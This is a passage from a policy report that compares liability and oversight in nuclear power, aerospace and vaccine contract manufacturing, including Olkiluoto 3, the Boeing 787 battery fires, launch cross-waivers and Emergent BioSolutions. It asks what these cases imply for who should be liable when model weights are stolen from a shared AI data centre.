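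The judgment is only a partial guide to responsibility for AI infrastructure. Linklaters' *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse* describes it as a ruling that applies Brazilian law to Brazilian facts. English courts treat foreign law as a question of fact, on which each side calls experts, so O'Farrell's reading of Brazilian law does not bind other judges even in England. The statute covers environmental damage, so the owners of a data centre in Brazil could count as polluters because of exhaust from its gas turbines, but not because of the theft of model weights.

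Her reasoning on joint control may be more useful elsewhere. Neither owner of Samarco could normally pass a decision alone, but she held that they controlled it together because their agreement let them settle matters in advance and instruct the board. California's AI safety law does not define control. If the three owners in the theft example had a similar agreement, the state's attorney general could use her reasoning to argue that they jointly control the project company, and that their revenue therefore counts in deciding whether the company is a large developer.

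## Nuclear power: one liable operator, many builders

Victims of the Samarco dam collapse waited ten years for a court to rule that BHP was liable. Nuclear law settles who will pay before a plant opens. Under a rule called liability channelling, all claims for an accident go to the plant's operator, no matter who caused it. The operator has to pay even if a supplier's faulty valve released the radiation.

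### What the nuclear conventions do

Two treaties from the early 1960s, the Paris Convention and the Vienna Convention, established channelling in much of Europe and in many countries elsewhere. Under both, the operator is strictly liable for nuclear damage, with a few exceptions such as war, and victims cannot sue the builder, the designer or component makers. The operator must hold insurance or other financial security. The operator's country may cap this liability, but not below the treaty's minimum, which is €700 million under the revised Paris Convention, in force since 2022. The courts of one country, normally the one where the accident happened, hear all the claims.

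The operator can recover what it pays only from a supplier whose contract expressly allows this, or from an individual who meant to cause the damage. A supplier whose contract gives the operator no such right therefore owes nothing for an accident, even if the supplier was grossly careless. BP's indemnities at Macondo also moved costs between companies, but outsiders could still sue the contractors. Channelling liability to the operator takes that right away from victims, so it protects suppliers more than those indemnities did, and more than the waivers that spaceflight companies exchange.

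Governments accepted this because suppliers would not risk their whole business on one component, and because insurers had limited capacity for nuclear risk. If 30 suppliers had each insured themselves against the same meltdown, duplicate cover would have used up most of that capacity.

Japan belongs to neither treaty, but its law works in much the same way. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the operator, TEPCO, had to compensate the victims, and people who sued the reactor suppliers GE, Hitachi and Toshiba lost. Japan sets no cap on an operator's liability, but that did not ensure TEPCO could pay. It needed financial help from the government to compensate the victims.

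### A $5 billion claim in the United States

The United States reaches a similar economic result through insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, victims may still sue a supplier, but the plant's insurance covers anyone who is liable, so the supplier can lose the case without paying. After a severe release of radiation, the reactor's owner must give up most of its legal defences, as the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains.

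The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, requires two layers of cover. The first is $500 million of private insurance for each site. The second is a commitment by the owners of all the reactors in the scheme to share any costs above that amount equally, up to about $158 million for each reactor. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* counts 95 reactors, which makes the second layer worth about $15 billion and the two layers together $15.5 billion. A 5 percent surcharge can raise the total to about $16.3 billion. Above that, Congress would decide whether to provide more, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from. Congress last renewed the scheme in 2024, and it can now cover new reactors licensed up to the end of 2065.

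Suppose an accident at one reactor causes $5 billion of damage to the public.

| Who pays | Amount | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| The site's own insurance | $500 million | $0.50 billion |
| Owners of all 95 reactors, first year, $24.7 million for each reactor | About $2.35 billion | $2.85 billion |
| Owners of all 95 reactors, second year, about $22.7 million for each reactor | About $2.15 billion | $5.00 billion |

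The owners would pay about $47.4 million for each reactor, less than a third of the maximum. They would make the second payment a year later because the scheme limits what they owe in any one year, which protects their finances but makes the victims wait. A federal court would also have to approve a plan for which claims to pay first, because the payments would exceed 15 percent of the fund (about $2.3 billion). In the theft example, a loss of the same size left the victims $4 billion short because the project company had only $1 billion.

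No American accident has yet drawn on the second layer. The largest payout, about $71 million in claims and legal costs, followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated, and the families returned several thousand dollars they had not needed. Contested claims took much longer, and the last of the litigation ended in 2003.

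The second layer gives every owner a financial interest in the safety of the country's worst-run plant. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams that include staff from other plants to inspect each reactor. But sharing the cost also weakens each owner's incentive to prevent accidents, because an owner whose reactor fails pays the same second-layer charge per reactor as everyone else.

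A reactor owner has another strong reason to prevent a meltdown, since it would lose the reactor and have to clean up the site. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance for the cleanup. AI developers and hosts have less at stake on the site itself. If thieves copy model weights, the data centre still works and the host can keep collecting rent.

### Several owners on one licence

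Many American reactors have several owners. The two newest, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, belong to Georgia Power (45.7 percent), Oglethorpe Power (30 percent), MEAG Power (22.7 percent) and the city of Dalton (1.6 percent). Southern Nuclear, a sister company of Georgia Power, operates them but owns no share.

The NRC names the owners on the licence along with the operator. Only Southern Nuclear may run the reactors, while the others are licensed to possess them. An owner is therefore subject to the regulator even if it has no part in running the reactors. If AI data centres had licences like this, the investment fund in the theft example would be named on one, even though it has never hired guards or handled the servers.

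Being on the licence does not make each owner liable for everything. This matters most for decommissioning, which means dismantling a closed reactor and cleaning up the site. The work costs hundreds of millions of dollars when the plant no longer earns anything, so the NRC makes owners set money aside in advance. In a 1997 policy statement, the NRC accepted that co-owners normally divide these costs according to their shares. It reserved the right to impose joint and several liability in highly unusual situations, if an owner had defaulted and public safety would otherwise suffer. Owners with trivial shares would be exempt.

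Suppose decommissioning a reactor costs $1 billion and an owner with a 30 percent share goes bankrupt without having saved anything. The other owners owe $700 million, and normally the NRC would not ask them for the missing $300 million. It could do so if the reactor would otherwise stay in a dangerous state. This compromise makes investors' bills fairly predictable while giving them some reason to care whether their partners can pay, but nobody knows in advance which situations will count as highly unusual.

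### Olkiluoto 3: the concrete nobody had approved

Finland's Olkiluoto 3 reactor shows that a clear rule on liability may do little for the quality of the work. The Finnish power company TVO ordered the plant from a consortium of the French company Areva and the German company Siemens under a turnkey contract, in which the supplier delivers a finished plant. TVO still held the licence and was clearly responsible for nuclear safety under Finnish law. *Safety Culture Assurance in the Supply Chain of a NPP Construction Project* (Reiman and Viitanen, 2018) explains this rule for a later plant with the same kind of contract.

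The work itself was spread much more widely. *Managing Safety In Subcontractor Networks*, co-written by researchers who took part in the Finnish investigations, reports that there were around 2,000 subcontractors and that about 20 languages were spoken on the site.

In October 2005 workers poured 12,000 cubic metres of concrete for part of the base slab, including the section under the reactor. Several organisations had specified and tested the mixture, but the pumps kept clogging during the pour. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *First Construction Experience Synthesis Report 2008-2011* (2012), the plant supplier asked for concrete that was easier to pump, and the batching plant changed the amount of filler. The filler was damper than assumed in the calculations, so the mixture had too much water relative to cement, which can weaken concrete.

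*STUK's views on operating experiences from construction and commissioning phases of Olkiluoto* (Routamo, 2023) reports that TVO, the company responsible for the reactor, and the Finnish regulator, STUK, learned only months later, when the test results arrived, that the batching plant had changed the concrete mixture. Further tests found that the slab under the reactor was stronger than the specification required, but nobody had known this when the plant changed the mixture. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the investigation into the concrete stopped work for eight weeks and led to an extra layer of concrete.

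### What the 2006 inquiry found

STUK opened an inquiry in 2006 into how safety requirements had passed from TVO through the supplier to the subcontractors. It examined three cases, including the concrete.

The inquiry found that Areva often chose the lowest bidders, many of which had never worked on a nuclear plant, and then failed to supervise them closely enough. According to Reiman and Viitanen, the invitation to tender for the concrete work did not spell out the special nuclear requirements. A contractor could therefore bid a low price for an ordinary building job and learn only later about the paperwork that nuclear work required.

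The steel liner showed similar problems. This gas-tight shell inside the concrete containment building is meant to keep radioactive material from leaking out after an accident. Analysgruppen's *Reaktorn Olkiluoto 3 försenad och fördyrad* (2009), a Swedish fact sheet, lists overly wide weld gaps in the liner among the project's most important defects. BankTrack, a campaign group, says that workers at a Polish yard with no nuclear experience welded the liner by hand and cut holes in the wrong places. BankTrack is not a neutral source, but its account is consistent with the inquiry's criticism of how Areva chose subcontractors.

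KHL's *Further reactor delays* (2008) quotes STUK's conclusion that the consortium's members "have not fully complied with expectations" on safety culture. Most subcontractors thought the safety training was about avoiding injuries at work, and did not connect their welding or concreting with a possible release of radiation decades later. Managers told investigators that workers did not need to know much about nuclear safety as long as they followed instructions. But following instructions is not enough when a pump clogs and somebody has to decide whether a small change matters.

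More inspection was not enough to solve this. Quality checks found hundreds of deviations in the first couple of months of construction. The project hired more inspectors, who found still more deviations, but nobody analysed them for patterns. Nuclear Engineering International describes a factory where large steel forgings had not cooled properly because a propeller in the cooling pond was not running. TVO, Areva and STUK had all inspected the factory without noticing, and the manufacturer had to recast four of the five pieces.

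STUK's report also criticised the chain of command from TVO through the supplier to the subcontractor as too long. Managers in the middle had no authority to step in immediately. The report recommended a responsible manager for every unit of work, with the power to give subcontractors binding orders. STUK's chief investigator, Seija Suksi, conceded that the regulator itself had no systematic way to analyse its findings and their root causes.

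### Why the problems continued

Problems with the liner continued after the recommendations. In June 2007, inspectors found more defects in its welds than the rules allowed. The circumference of one ring was 17 millimetres greater than that of the ring below it, and nobody had properly allowed for the difference before the welders joined them. In July STUK made TVO stop all welding on the liner, and the repairs lasted until the end of October. In September 2008, STUK found the Polish manufacturer using a welding procedure qualified only for a lower safety class.

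Laaksonen, STUK's director general, draws on this experience in *Lessons for the next NPP projects* (2011). The supplier had trained newcomers and audited companies, but had not always managed to monitor the supply chain beyond its main supplier. In some cases TVO, the supplier and STUK had all approved a design change that never reached the manufacturer. In another case, two sets of emergency generators were supposed to differ enough that one fault could not stop both, but separate supply chains had bought identical air coolers from the same manufacturer. Both sets could have failed in extreme cold, even though each buyer may have followed its own contract.

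Laaksonen proposed writing the requirements into the top contract and passing the relevant ones down unchanged, in terms each company understands. The contracts should also state how companies report deviations and pass on agreed changes. He warned that audits and certificates do not reliably show whether a manufacturer is competent, and preferred to look at its workshop and earlier products.

Olkiluoto's reactor began regular operation in 2023, about 14 years later than planned. In defence of channelling, there was no nuclear accident during construction, and the checks eventually caught the faults. Because TVO was clearly responsible, STUK could order it to stop work when the welds were bad, without first deciding which of several companies was at fault. But TVO could act on its responsibility only after it learned what its subcontractors were doing, and STUK's inquiry found that this information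 moved too slowly.

### Should AI developers be the liable operators?

Several scholars want to adapt the nuclear model to AI. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes making developers of the most capable models strictly and exclusively liable, up to a limit, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would have to insure that liability. Insurers would study the risks, monitor developers and press for stricter regulation to protect their money.

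The nuclear record gives some support to the insurance part. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that nuclear insurers work hard to price each site's risk. But their policies stop at a fixed limit, so they have little reason to price the worst accidents. A site with a single reactor pays an average premium of about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover, and that premium is almost no guide to the chance of a $90 billion disaster.

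*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI. Some critics object that nuclear weapons involve central control and clear physical limits, and the paper replies that it compares AI with civilian power plants. This answers the objection about weapons, but power plants also have clear physical limits, and the paper accepts that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes can seem less clear than those of nuclear ones.

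In a compute venture, channelling all liability to the developer would spare victims a dispute over which company had been careless. It would also free the host from liability. Oracle at Abilene and SpaceX at Colossus would owe the victims of a theft nothing, even if their own guards had let the thieves in and, in SpaceX's case, the stolen model belonged to a competitor.

Suppose that in the theft example, better guards at the cloud company's site would cost $5 million a year and cut the annual chance of a theft from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, preventing $10 million of expected harm a year. If the developer bears all the liability, the cloud company gains nothing by hiring them. The developer would gain, and it could pay the cloud company to hire them, but only if it can check that the guards are doing their job. Checking another company's work can be difficult, as it was for TVO, which could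 not tell for months what was in its own concrete.

To keep suppliers careful, the developer's contract could let it recover money from a careless host, as the nuclear conventions allow. A government could also punish careless suppliers without making them compensate victims. The US Energy Department covers its nuclear contractors' full liability to the public, but it can fine most of them for safety violations, and their employees and directors can face criminal penalties. Under such a rule, a host would not have to compensate the hospitals but could still be fined for its carelessness.

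A cap on liability causes a different problem. If the law capped the developer's liability at $2 billion, the better guards would save it and its insurer only $4 million a year, less than the guards cost, so neither would pay for them. Critics of Price-Anderson make the same complaint, calling its cap an unjustified subsidy. The damage at Fukushima exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Liability for a similar accident involving three reactors at one American site would be capped at $47.8 billion, leaving more than $42 billion for Congress to consider.

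Supporters answer that victims get a reliable and fairly quick source of money up to the cap, which ordinary lawsuits may not provide. This argument is good if the alternative is a bankrupt project company, but weaker if the developer could have paid more than the cap. A government could reduce the subsidy by charging developers for the risk it takes on above the cap, but it would have to estimate that risk with very little data.

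AI also has too few developers to make the second layer affordable the way 95 reactors do. If ten developers shared the $4.5 billion remaining after the first $500 million, each would owe $450 million, almost ten times the charge for one reactor. They would have a strong reason to inspect each other, as reactor operators do. But they compete directly, so each would hesitate to show its rivals its training methods or its security.

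The hardest feature of nuclear liability to copy for AI is its reliance on a fixed site. A nuclear accident usually starts at a known plant, whose licence identifies the operator, and the plant's location determines which court hears the claims. An AI model can run in several countries at once, and stolen weights running on a stranger's machines can cause damage years later. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what would count as an "AI incident" and how much cover incidents of different severity should have. If thieves modified a stolen model before using it to attack a bank, the developer could argue that it was no longer the same model. A law could avoid some of these disputes by covering only losses that follow a theft from a particular data centre, which has a fixed location, but victims would still have to prove that the attackers used the stolen copy.

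## Aerospace: the Boeing 787 battery and the waivers of spaceflight

In nuclear power, one company pays for an accident no matter who caused it, while in aviation, one company holds the approval for an aircraft's design, regardless of who designed it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues this approval, called a type certificate. The company that applies for it must show that the whole aircraft meets the safety rules, including parts it neither designed nor made.

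Boeing relied heavily on this arrangement for its 787 airliner, launched in 2004. It asked its main partners to design and build whole sections, such as the wings, and to pay much of the development cost, which they would recover as Boeing delivered aircraft. This made them investors as well as suppliers, but Boeing alone applied for the type certificate.

Boeing hired the French company Thales to design the system that converts and stores the 787's electrical power. Thales hired the Japanese company GS Yuasa to design and make the batteries, and another firm, Securaplane, to make the chargers. GS Yuasa then hired a fifth company to make the circuit boards that monitor each battery. Each company kept the rights to its own designs.

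### Two failures in 52,000 hours

On January 7, 2013, cleaners noticed smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston's airport. The passengers and crew had already left. A mechanic found flames at the battery that starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. Firefighters took about 80 minutes to remove the battery, and one of them got a minor burn. The aircraft had been in service for less than three weeks and had flown 169 hours. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing.

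The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents but does not regulate the industry, examined the Boston fire. Its *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) traces the fire to a short circuit inside one of the battery's eight lithium-ion cells. The cell went into thermal runaway, in which heat drives reactions that produce more heat, and the runaway spread to the other seven cells.

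Boeing had told the FAA to expect a cell to vent (burst open and release smoke) about once in 10 million flight hours. All 787s combined had flown fewer than 52,000 hours when the second battery failed. If Boeing's figure had been right, the chance of two or more such failures in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000. The observed rate was about one per 26,000 hours, almost 400 times higher than Boeing's estimate. Two failures are enough to discredit that estimate, though not to establish the true rate.

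### The assumption behind the approval

GS Yuasa based the estimate on about 14,000 industrial cells it had made to a similar design. None had failed, so the company used a standard statistical method to work out how often such a cell might fail. The NTSB did not object to the method, but it found no documented comparison between the working life of an industrial cell and that of an aircraft cell, which goes through repeated changes of altitude.

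A second assumption, that a short circuit inside a battery cell could not start a fire, did more damage. Boeing's analysis had concluded that only overcharging could start one, and that a short circuit would make only the affected cell vent. Boeing classed a battery fire as catastrophic, with a limit of one in a billion flight hours, and smoke without fire as hazardous, with a limit of one in 10 million. Short circuits therefore fell under a limit a hundred times looser, and Boeing did not require the battery to withstand a fire that began with one.

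The belief that the heat would not spread rested mainly on one test. In November 2006, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a charged battery to cause a short circuit. The cell smoked, and its neighbours warmed up but did not vent. The test used an early version of the battery at the temperature of a typical flight, and the battery's metal case was not grounded, although it would be in the aircraft. After the two failures, investigators repeated the test under other conditions.

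| Who ran the nail test | Temperature | Grounded case? | Did the runaway spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | Typical of a flight, about 50–59°F | No | No |
| NTSB and the testing company UL | 158°F, the battery's permitted maximum | No | Yes, to every cell |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | 158°F | Yes | Yes |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | 86°F | Yes | Yes |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | 86°F | No | No |

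The 2006 result was probably genuine, since the last Japanese test, which also used an ungrounded case, had the same outcome. But the 2006 result didn't apply to a battery installed in a 787.

The companies also had two warnings. In November 2006 a development battery caught fire at Securaplane's building, and investigators suspected an internal short circuit followed by overcharging. In July 2009 a cell vented during a test of the whole electrical system. GS Yuasa and Thales redesigned the battery each time, with Boeing's approval, mostly to prevent improper charging. The FAA knew about both events. The NTSB pointed out that the 2009 test was not designed to study whether heat would spread, so the survival of the neighbouring cells gave little support to the nail test.

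The FAA had already written a rule against this danger. In 2007 it issued nine special conditions for the 787's lithium-ion batteries, because its existing rules did not cover them well. The second required the design to "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". But Boeing's battery specification didn't cover what should happen if one cell went into runaway, so no certification test forced a cell into runaway to see whether the others would follow. The FAA approved the test plan without asking for such a test. The NTSB thought a likely reason was that no document linked each special condition to a design requirement and then to a test.

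Each party could therefore point to a requirement it had met. GS Yuasa's battery had passed inspection against the drawings, and Boeing had carried out the tests and analyses the FAA had agreed to. A data centre could fail in the same way. In the theft example, the cloud company might meet its standard for guards and the developer its standard for encryption, while both assumed that an intruder who reached a running server could not get the keys. Separate audits of the two companies would find nothing wrong, so someone would have to try to steal a model from the working site to expose the flaw.

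### Who checked the battery maker

The NTSB criticised oversight at every level. Its investigators saw workers at GS Yuasa's factory flatten rolled electrodes by hand, which left wrinkles, and weld near open cells, which could drop metal particles into them. Either defect can cause a short circuit. The factory scanned finished cells, but the scans were too coarse to show wrinkles or small debris. GS Yuasa told the NTSB it had not known the scans could miss debris.

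Thales had audited GS Yuasa twice and found 11 problems, none directly about how it made cells or batteries. Boeing had never audited GS Yuasa and relied on Thales to do so. Boeing had an inspector at the factory, but the contracts limited that inspector to items on an agreed checklist. After the fires, Boeing audited the suppliers itself and found 17 breaches of its requirements.

The FAA had not audited GS Yuasa either. Its automated system for choosing suppliers to visit did not select the company because the FAA's Seattle office regarded the battery as a redundant system and therefore not critical. The FAA also lets approved Boeing employees make some certification findings on its behalf. Both these employees and the FAA's engineers reviewed the safety assessment, but neither group noticed that it left out the worst effects of a short circuit.

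France's air accident investigators objected to parts of the NTSB's report, writing that nobody had proved that wrinkles caused lithium deposits in these cells, that the teardown of the burned battery had found no debris, and that one important overheating test had exceeded the battery's specified power. The investigators were not entirely independent, because Thales was their technical adviser, but the NTSB also conceded that it could not establish what had caused the short circuit. The objection weakens the case against GS Yuasa's factory but does little to weaken the case against Boeing, because a battery should contain a short circuit whatever started it. In its formal finding of cause, the NTSB faulted Boeing for leaving out the necessary design requirements and the FAA for not noticing the omission.

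In March 2014, a joint team from the FAA and Boeing had reached a more favourable conclusion, finding that the 787 "was soundly designed" and that both organisations had effective ways to find and correct problems. The team had reviewed the whole aircraft, so its conclusion could be right about most of the 787, but its members were assessing their own employers' work.

### What one approval holder made possible

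Once the danger was visible, the single approval worked well. The FAA grounded American 787s on the day of the second failure, and Japan's regulator followed the next day. Neither had to decide first whether the fault lay in the cells, the charger or the wiring. The FAA ordered airlines not to fly the 787 until they had modified the battery system in a way it approved, and Boeing, as the approval holder, had to develop the modification.

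Boeing and its contractors ran more than 40 kinds of test. Boeing then added insulation between the cells and put the battery in a sealed steel enclosure, with a duct to carry smoke and heat out of the aircraft. The FAA's order requiring the new design took effect on April 26, 100 days after the grounding. Boeing had not found the cause of the short circuit, but it didn't need to, because the new design was built to protect the aircraft when a cell failed. If each company had been responsible only for its own share of the work, they could have spent those 100 days arguing about the cause.

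No AI data centre has an approval of this kind, so a regulator that learned of a dangerous weakness at Abilene would have to work out which of several companies could fix it. The 787 also shows the limit of the method, because Boeing had full responsibility for the battery but saw little of the company that made it. Drug makers have the same difficulty with contract factories. The NTSB told Boeing and the FAA to oversee suppliers at every tier more closely. It also recommended that the FAA, where practicable, set up a panel of independent experts early in the certification of any new technology. Such a panel would have had no contract or schedule to protect, and might well have questioned whether a single nail test was enough.

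### Launch waivers and insurance

Companies that launch rockets do almost the opposite of concentrating responsibility in one company. They agree in advance not to sue each other, an arrangement called a cross-waiver, and they buy insurance to cover harm to everyone else.

Under the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, every launch licence obliges the launch company to exchange waivers with its customers and contractors. Each company bears the damage to its own property and takes responsibility for injuries to its own employees, even if another company in the project was careless. Outsiders sign no waiver, so they can still sue any of the companies, including suppliers, whom they could not sue under nuclear liability channelling.

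The launch company must insure against outsiders' claims up to the "maximum probable loss", which the FAA calculates for each licence. *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), defines this as the largest loss that has at least a 1 in 10 million chance of happening. The FAA cannot require more than $500 million of this insurance, or more than insurers will sell at a reasonable price. For damage to government property, the threshold is 1 in 100,000 and the limit is $100 million.

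The policy has to protect the launch company, its customer, all their contractors and the government. It must pay even if the launch company goes bankrupt. A similar rule would solve one problem in the theft example, where the developer has no money left. The insurer also gives up its right to recover its payments from a careless participant.

If claims exceed the required insurance, the government may pay up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, roughly $4 billion today. It will not pay if the launch company caused the harm by wilful misconduct, and it can pay only if Congress provides the money. Congress created the scheme in 1988 as a temporary measure and keeps extending it. Satellite Today's *Launch Indemnification Extended Another Five Years* (2004) reports the argument for the fourth extension, that American launch companies could not compete with foreign ones unless the government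 shared the risk. SpaceNews reported in December 2024 that the annual defence bill would move the expiry date from September 2025 to September 2028, and the current law, as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, has the later date.

Ground Based Space Matters' *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry “Indemnification”* (2018) describes a hypothetical foreign company with an American licence that has to buy $100 million of insurance and then causes more than $1 billion of damage. Suppose the damage to outsiders is exactly $1 billion, the rocket was carrying a customer's $300 million satellite, and a careless engine supplier caused the crash.

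| Loss | Amount | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's satellite | $300 million | The customer or its own insurer, because it has waived its claim against the engine supplier |
| Outsiders' losses, first part | $100 million | The launch company's insurer |
| Outsiders' losses, the rest, if Congress agrees | $900 million | The US government |
| The same $900 million, if Congress refuses | $900 million | The engine supplier and any other company that is legally liable, if they can pay |

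Ground Based Space Matters notes that Congress might well refuse, because it may not want to spend public money on a foreign company's accident. The outsiders would then depend on the finances of an engine supplier they had probably never heard of.

The size of the insured layer depends on a probability that the FAA can only estimate, as Boeing did for its cells. If the FAA judged the billion-dollar accident to be slightly less likely than 1 in 10 million, it would leave that accident out of the calculation. *US Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems Insurance and Indemnification Considerations* (2025) cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the FAA's method has at times been outdated. It also cites official warnings that private insurers have limited capacity for the largest launch risks. A higher insurance requirement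 might therefore be hard to meet.

### The Space Station agreement

The governments that built the International Space Station adopted a broader waiver. The eCFR's *Cross-Waiver of Liability* (2008) contains NASA's rules for applying it. Each partner gives up its claims against the other partners, their contractors and suppliers at every level, their users, and the employees of any of these. It must also require its own contractors and users to sign the same waiver. If a Japanese supplier's faulty part wrecked a European laboratory on the station, Europe would normally have to pay to replace it.

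Under the waiver, injured people and the families of those killed can still sue. Partners can still bring claims over wilful misconduct, intellectual property, and another partner's failure to perform its obligations under their agreement. Gross negligence is not an exception, so a partner that was extremely careless but did not intend harm keeps its protection. At Macondo, by contrast, the judge said that gross negligence by Transocean or Halliburton would cancel that company's release from BP's claims. NASA's station waiver doesn't apply where the commercial launch law does, so a licensed launch to the station follows the insurance rules above.

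### Do waivers make partners more open or more careless?

Under NASA's rules, the purpose of the station waiver is to encourage participation in space projects. A small supplier could hardly afford to put a $20,000 part on a space station if it might have to pay for the station. Defenders of waivers give a different reason, that partners share information more freely when they cannot sue each other. This is plausible, because an engineer who doubts a valve can say so the day before a launch without creating evidence for the customer's lawyers.

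The 787 gives the defence only limited support. Boeing, Thales and GS Yuasa told each other about the 2006 fire and the 2009 failure. They missed the danger because they trusted a weak test, and a waiver would not have made them repeat it. The companies kept their designs from each other mainly to protect their intellectual property, and even the station waiver excludes intellectual property claims. Anthropic and SpaceX would have the same reason for secrecy, since they sell competing models. A waiver would help by letting SpaceX admit to a break-in without fear of a lawsuit from Anthropic, but it wouldn't persuade either company to show the other how it trains its models.

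Accident investigations can also encourage openness without taking away the right to sue. By law, nobody can use an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, and the NTSB does not assign legal blame. In the battery investigation, GS Yuasa and Thales both took part as technical advisers, while airlines and passengers kept their claims. The NTSB never received the resolution settings of GS Yuasa's scanner, so disclosure was incomplete, but the investigation still produced a detailed public account of a fault that spanned four organisations.

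The objection to waivers is that they remove a reason for care. Suppose an engine supplier could spend $1 million on an extra inspection that cut the chance of a failed launch from 2 percent to 1 percent. If the rocket and satellite were worth $400 million, the inspection would save their owners $4 million on average. A supplier that had to pay for the loss would have a good reason to inspect, but one with a waiver would have nothing to gain from it, except perhaps protecting its reputation and its next order.

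Launch companies have partial answers. Their own rockets are at stake, so they can demand the inspection in the contract and refuse to fly without it. The station rules also help, because a partner can still sue another for breaking its obligations under the agreement, although a court would probably read that exception narrowly to keep it from defeating the waiver. These answers work best between companies that deal with each other directly, and are weaker further down the supply chain, where the customer may not know the supplier exists.

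The objection is more serious for a compute venture, because most of the harm from stolen weights would fall on outsiders. In a failed launch, the partners usually lose the most, and they can sensibly agree to absorb their own losses. Partners in a data centre could do the same for damaged chips or interrupted training. A waiver between the partners would neither reduce what the hospitals and banks in the theft example could claim nor compensate them.

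Insurance on the launch model, at its $500 million limit, would cover a tenth of those victims' $5 billion loss, and most of the rest would depend on Congress. The coverage period would also be too short. For an orbital launch, the required insurance can end 30 days after the rocket releases its payload, when the danger to people on the ground has mostly passed. Thieves who copied a model could wait much longer than that before using it.

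## Pharmaceuticals: the vaccine plant shared by two companies

Drug companies often hire other firms to make their products, but American law still holds the drug companies responsible for those products, much as aviation law held Boeing responsible for a battery it had not designed. In 2020 two competitors, Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca, hired the same contract manufacturer, Emergent BioSolutions, which made the active ingredients of both their COVID-19 vaccines at its Bayview plant in Baltimore. The US government paid Emergent to reserve space there for the vaccines. Emergent's position was much like that of a company that hosts two rival developers' AI models in one data centre.

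### How one vaccine got into the other

Both vaccines use a harmless virus, called a viral vector, to carry genetic instructions into the body. A factory grows the vector in tanks of living cells, where a trace of the wrong virus can multiply.

Staff of the congressional Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis reconstructed the accident in *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021). Emergent made the affected Johnson & Johnson batch between January 19 and February 21, 2021. On March 5 Johnson & Johnson's quality tests gave an abnormal result, and by March 15 further tests had confirmed that the batch contained a vector that did not belong in the vaccine. Emergent concluded that the most probable cause was contact with waste leaving the area where it made AstraZeneca's vaccine.

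Johnson & Johnson tested the batch before anyone processed it further, so it never reached a patient. Johnson & Johnson told Emergent about the contamination on March 16, but Emergent didn't tell AstraZeneca and the US health department until March 26, three weeks after the first abnormal result. AstraZeneca's virus had escaped from the area where AstraZeneca's vaccine was made, and for those three weeks the company had no reason to look for a leak.

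### Fifteen million doses or nearly 400 million?

Press reports at the end of March 2021 put the loss at up to 15 million doses. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) put it at nearly 400 million. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. One Johnson & Johnson batch makes about 15 million doses, so the first figure is the single batch contaminated with AstraZeneca's virus. The second counts every unusable dose from the plant, whatever the reason.

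| Lost vaccine | Batches | Million doses |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson, November 2020 to April 2021 | 13 | 195 |
| AstraZeneca, July 2020 to April 2021 | About 19 | 45.6 |
| AstraZeneca, expired in storage | – | 59.6 |
| Johnson & Johnson, August 2021 to February 2022 | 6 | 90 |
| **Total in May 2022** | | **390.2** |
| Johnson & Johnson, the other batches from the same period | 9 | 135 |
| **Total in August 2022** | | **525.2** |

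The last addition comes from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions Rendered 135* (2022). Fierce Pharma's *Emergent destroyed up to 400M COVID-19 vaccines, far more than previously known* reports that Emergent and US officials had disclosed a loss of 85 million doses before these investigations.

Emergent BioSolutions disputes the 400 million figure in *Emergent Response to New Congressional Report*, arguing that nobody can reliably convert an unfinished batch into doses and that rejecting a bad batch is simply quality control. The first point is fair, and the total also includes AstraZeneca doses that expired while they waited for clearance, some of them from batches the regulator eventually allowed AstraZeneca to export. The second point is weaker, because Johnson & Johnson lost 13 of its 24 batches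 (54 percent) before the shutdown in April 2021, and its staff told investigators that Emergent's reject rate was higher than they normally saw. Microbes and equipment failure spoiled at least four of the 13 lost batches. The regulator authorised the release of the other 11 batches, about 165 million doses, after testing showed that they were safe.

### What the audits had found

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces "current good manufacturing practice", the minimum standards for making a drug. Several inspectors had judged Bayview against those standards before it made any commercial batches.

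| Who checked | When | What they found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA, the government agency that funds emergency medicines | April 1, 2020 | "Substantial evidence" that the plant broke the standards | The government awarded Emergent $628 million on May 24 |
| FDA | April 2020 | Untrained staff; poor separation of areas to prevent mix-ups | In June the FDA told Emergent it was not ready for commercial work |
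| AstraZeneca | June 2020 | Weak contamination control, faulty cleaning | AstraZeneca accepted Emergent's repair plan and signed a full contract on July 24 |
| Johnson & Johnson | June 2020 | A "deficient" strategy against virus contamination | Johnson & Johnson signed on July 1, three weeks before it sent its written findings |
| An adviser to the government's vaccine programme | June 17, 2020 | "Significant" risks in staffing and compliance | The government added $30 million on July 23 |

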